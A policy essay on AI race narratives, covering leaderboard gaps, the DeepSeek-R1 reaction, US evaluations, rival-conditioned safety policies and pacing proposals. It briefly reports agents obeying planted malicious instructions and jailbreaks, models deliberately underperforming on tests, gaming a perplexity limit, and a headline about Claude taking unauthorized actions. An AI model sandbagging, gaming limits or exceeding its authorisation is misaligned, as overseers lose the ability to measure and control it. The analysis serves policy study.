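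The term "code red" is weaker evidence of panic than it sounds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

Researchers could better isolate the effect of rankings by studying index revisions. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September 2026, OpenAI's five-point deficit disappeared within a week, although neither leading model had changed. If companies published how long they tested each model, researchers could check whether testing times changed after revisions like this. Revenue, computing power and the models would be nearly the same before and after, so a consistent change in testing times would be hard to explain without the ranking.

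### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 attracted limited attention until DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the following weekend, according to eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*. The Decoder (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January. President Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

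When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that China had almost caught up. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, R1 has 139.7 points and OpenAI's o1, the leader at the time, has 142.7. When R1 came out, the first American model to outscore it was about five weeks old, and the most recent American record-holder that it outscored was about four months old. R1 was therefore unusually close to the frontier, although it did not lead.

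Investors reacted more to cost than to rank. eNCA reports that DeepSeek shook the industry mainly by claiming to have built R1 for a fraction of what its rivals were spending. The most quoted figure, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out research, staff and failed experiments. More precise benchmark scores would not have corrected this misunderstanding, because benchmarks don't measure the cost of development.

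Altman praised R1 and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases but would not change its research focus, according to The Decoder. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had trained its model, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). Companies can compete by studying a rival without doing less safety work.

OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, came out on 31 January. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety testers had finished with the model and that OpenAI would release it in a couple of weeks, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to R1. Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is a stronger candidate for a safety lapse. OpenAI launched it on 2 February but didn't publish its system card until 25 February, when it made the tool available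 to more customers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI would have published the card earlier without DeepSeek.

### Washington's responses to the gap

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used R1's success to defend Trump's decision to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. But Trump cancelled the order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so he made the decision before R1's success.

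Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, before the stock-market fall, so DeepSeek cannot have been the main reason for having a plan, though it may have influenced the contents. His administration published the plan in July as *Winning the Race*. It called for less regulation of AI and told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international AI competition.

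CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek under this instruction in September 2025. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The scores supported a clear American lead, but Lutnick made a claim about American AI as a whole from a comparison with one Chinese company's models.

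The evaluation also produced useful safety evidence. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government that wants to show its companies are ahead therefore has a reason to test foreign models' safeguards, but less reason to publicise weaknesses in its own companies' models.

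The public message had changed by April 2026, when *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford HAI's finding that the gap had nearly closed. Two weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month gap. The same Stanford report put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's, so Stanford HAI was not claiming that the countries had equal resources. No public record shows an American agency or company dropping a safety test because of either estimate.

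Officials can slow a release even while they say that the country must stay ahead of China. In 2026, the federal government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, The Information reported. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. Anthropic had similarly limited its April release of Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills.

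### Who gains from claiming a lead or a deficit

A claimed lead helps a company attract customers, investors and staff. OpenAI needed all three in late 2025. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had, by some measures, overtaken it in selling coding tools to businesses, and Goldman wrote that dozens of leading researchers had left OpenAI for Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. A government can also use a lead to promote its country's products abroad. Lutnick presented DeepSeek's weaknesses as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

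When asking a government for help, claiming to be behind or to have a shrinking lead is more useful than claiming a secure lead. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

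In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead in AI was "not wide and is narrowing", and gave DeepSeek as its example. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for continued freedom to train on copyrighted material. At the time, OpenAI was also telling customers that its models were the best available. Both claims can be true, since a company can be first while its country's lead shrinks, but each suited its audience.

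People can also use the same gap to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model performed nearly as well as American models that were seven to ten months older. He argued that this made export controls on chips to China more important. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips there, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then clarified that China was "nanoseconds behind" America. He argued that America should win over developers worldwide, including those in China. When people have an interest in a claim, that is a good reason to prefer estimates from groups that gain nothing from the answer, although the claim may still be true.

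Prediction markets give some people a direct financial interest in which AI company ranks first. On Polymarket, a betting site, traders buy contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. These contracts have paid out based on which company has the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at a set time, regardless of confidence intervals. Under rules the site used in 2025, an exact tie went to the company whose name came first alphabetically.

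The price of such a contract reflects how likely traders think a company is to finish first, not how large they expect its lead to be. In mid-November 2026 Google's best model was 15 points above Meta's, which predicts that Google's would win about 52% of their battles. Traders could be 95% sure that Google would finish the month in first place and still expect its model to be only slightly more popular with voters. The contracts also reward anyone who knows about an unannounced release or can influence a few votes in a close contest. There is no good evidence that these markets have changed how carefully companies test their models.

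### Is talk of a race dangerous in itself?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be harmful even if nobody is racing. Officials who believe that the winner takes everything may see safety rules as a handicap, treat the other country as an enemy and leave little time for public debate. Such talk can also lead to an actual race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh saw further dangers in the race itself and in one side winning it, and suggested describing AI as a shared project rather than a race.

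In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams reduces the leader's safety, just as a smaller lead does. With a lead of 0.4, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4. Hostile language could do as much damage as a false report that halves the lead, provided it makes the teams more hostile.

ÓhÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the story of such a race could lead American policymakers into a real one. His 2026 paper with three colleagues examines technology companies as "power brokers" in this supposed race. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. They warn that an American push to do so could lead to China overtaking the United States,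 war, or people losing control of AI.

Competition in AI would remain real even if people stopped calling it a race. Google was gaining users when Altman declared his code red, and Nvidia's investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars in a day. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves acknowledged that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. A government could also make a mistake by ignoring a serious rival.

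This reply is strong for companies competing for customers. It is weaker for the claim that two countries are racing to a single finish line, because rivals can sell similar products for years without one of them winning permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which assumes such a finish line exists. Neither short leads on the ECI nor a lag of several months is evidence that it does.

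Nobody has shown how much talk of a race affects AI safety, but experiments suggest that labels can matter. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play the same cooperation game under two names. About two-thirds cooperated at first when it was called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". In a similar experiment, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that the name had no effect when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. The name seems to work mainly by changing what people expect from each other. If the same is true of AI developers, talk of a race would do the most harm when they cannot see how carefully their rivals are testing.

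## Safety commitments that depend on who is ahead

Some developers' safety policies depend on their rivals' conduct or position. Such a developer can weaken a safeguard because it misjudged a rival, while still following its own policy.

### What the policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change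 and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that people who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected model, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's models would then prevent less harm.

This clause does not depend on who leads. A developer in tenth place could trigger it with a careless release, while one far ahead of OpenAI could not if its safeguards were good. Leaderboard noise therefore matters little, but OpenAI needs evidence about a rival's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, which general rankings don't measure. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews other companies' releases and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its protections, but much of a closed rival's security can't be seen from outside.

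Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. One weakness is that staying more protective than a rival means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Another is that small increases in risk can add up. If one unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a major attack and each further one adds a percentage point, five more developers could each truthfully say that their model adds little, but together they would raise the chance to 15%. The clause may change soon, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

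Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might weaken its own, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Time magazine reported that the February 2026 revision dropped Anthropic's pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

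The promise to match competitors can tighten Anthropic's rules as well as loosen them, since a rival that improves its safeguards raises the minimum. The promise to delay is less reliable because it depends on rank. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic was first, roughly tied for first or seventh, depending on the ranking. Its leaders can also consider its unreleased models, but they know much less about rivals' unreleased models and have a commercial interest in whether Anthropic is judged to be ahead. If every leading developer made the same promise and none thought it was clearly ahead, none would have to delay, even if all of them thought the danger was serious.

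Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause because it could apply before any rival had released anything dangerous.

### A lead as time for safety

The argument for making a delay conditional on leading is that a developer can use its lead to work on safety. A developer that is six months ahead, for example, can stop improving its models for up to six months and still be first.

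In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out plans for AI safety based on how much time might be available. In Plan A, a strong international agreement might allow about ten years of slower progress. In Plan B, the US government makes the problem a priority, which might allow one to three years. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to act, and it has its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the leading company will not use much of its lead for safety, so a small group of concerned staff does what it can. A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and that willingness is the main difference between Plans C and D.

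Leads between American companies may be too short for Plan C. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the ECI equaled just over four months of progress at the recent pace, but OpenAI roughly matched the model about a week later. A company that had begun a four-month pause because of that lead would have lost the lead almost immediately.

The lead over China is longer but hard to measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five to ten months behind the American frontier on the ECI. If American developers paused for eight months and the true lead was five, a Chinese developer could be ahead for the last three, so a cautious planner would assume a five-month lead. But the forward gap, the time China will take to match today's American frontier, matters more for a pause and may be longer. One forecast put it at 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview.

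A pause may also slow the follower. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American ones, by training on their models' answers or stealing their methods, and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. If a pause cut the pace of Chinese progress by a quarter, Chinese companies would need almost eleven months to close an eight-month gap.

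In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a lead measured in months, and that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A country with that advantage could let a rival catch up for a while and still have the means to pull ahead again. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls on chips breaking down.

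Even a secure lead may not leave enough time for safety work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

The idea can also be used to justify speed, because a company that plans to spend its lead on safety later has a reason to build as large a lead as possible first. If it always fears losing the lead, it may never spend any of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that competitors will feel pressure to follow, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He acknowledges that this works best from first place and that being ahead also speeds up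 the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy pushes others to race as well as to improve their safety, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes the point about second place, though he thinks the example is weaker there. That makes it harder to defend speeding up just to move from second to first.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

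In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In the second essay, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the delay.

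Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 ECI points, roughly half the margin of error in Epoch AI's September scores for leading models. If two models would otherwise have been level and the delay put one of them 1.6 points behind, the delayed model would still score higher about 28% of the time, assuming the errors were independent and as large as in September. The delay could therefore move Anthropic out of first place in a close contest, but nobody could tell from the scores whether it had.

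Even 1.6 points is probably too high, because it would require all progress to stop for six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 0.1 ECI points. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep testing training methods, improving existing models and using those models to help with experiments. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November. Anthropic gets the new model's help with research later, but its current models can do much of the same work.

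Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, studied this proposal with the AI Futures Project's model. The table compares the estimates, along with one for a limit on research computing:

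| Measure | Source | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
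| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Rapid self-improvement | About 1 year |

A two-week wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they probably share some errors, and they use different milestones. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days.

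The estimate of two to three days measures only the effect on capabilities. If Anthropic used the six weeks to protect its model's weights from theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Public scores cannot show whether this happened, but evaluators inside the company might be able to find out.

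### Rules that need no ranking

Many safety rules apply whether or not a developer is ahead. For example, OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The rule had its first real test in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). Axios reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of one kind of training and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI made these decisions without having to know whether Astra was better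 than Anthropic's best model.

Measuring a model against a threshold still involves error. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds on at least 50% of the tasks in a 100-task hacking test. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would score below the threshold almost half the time. If the developer instead treats a model as dangerous unless its whole 95% confidence interval is below 50%, the model must score about 40% or less to avoid that label. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" reflects this more cautious approach. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because a poor scaffold can hide a model's abilities and a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

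Some thresholds also take a long time to confirm. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, with an advance like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks. A developer could make about three such advances in three months, before it had enough evidence to apply the rule. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, but this sign is harder to define.

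A threshold will usually affect the leader first, even though it doesn't mention rank. If every developer follows the same rule and needs the same time to add safeguards, their order should stay roughly the same. But a rival that doesn't follow the rule can catch up while the leader pauses.

Waiting periods depend on deciding which models are much more capable than their predecessors. If a regulator used the ECI and required a wait only after a gain of more than three points, a developer could make a series of two-point improvements and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would close this loophole.

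Another possibility is a limit that all developers agree not to cross. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing one partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*(*i*) to the word fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* fragments is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*i*)).

A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower values mean better predictions, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other limits. Pachocki himself noted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues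 add that developers could game the limit, since a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If one fragment in 200 contained a Z and the model gave each of these a one-in-a-trillion chance, its perplexity on ordinary text would rise by more than 10%.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the inputs to AI research instead of measuring its results. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and no more than 15% could go to capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company now uses 64% for this, so the cap would cut it by about three-quarters. Auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult when the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Because the cap is a percentage, the companies with the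 most computing power would stay ahead, which might make them more willing to accept it.

Leaders have similar reasons to favor a simultaneous pause, and followers have reasons to refuse one. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government action to slow development could mainly protect established companies. Supporters of pacing still want some coordination, because a company that slows down alone may lose its position. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such coordination. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

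Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place. Inspectors could enforce an agreed pause without knowing which company was ahead, but they would need enough access to detect a hidden training run.
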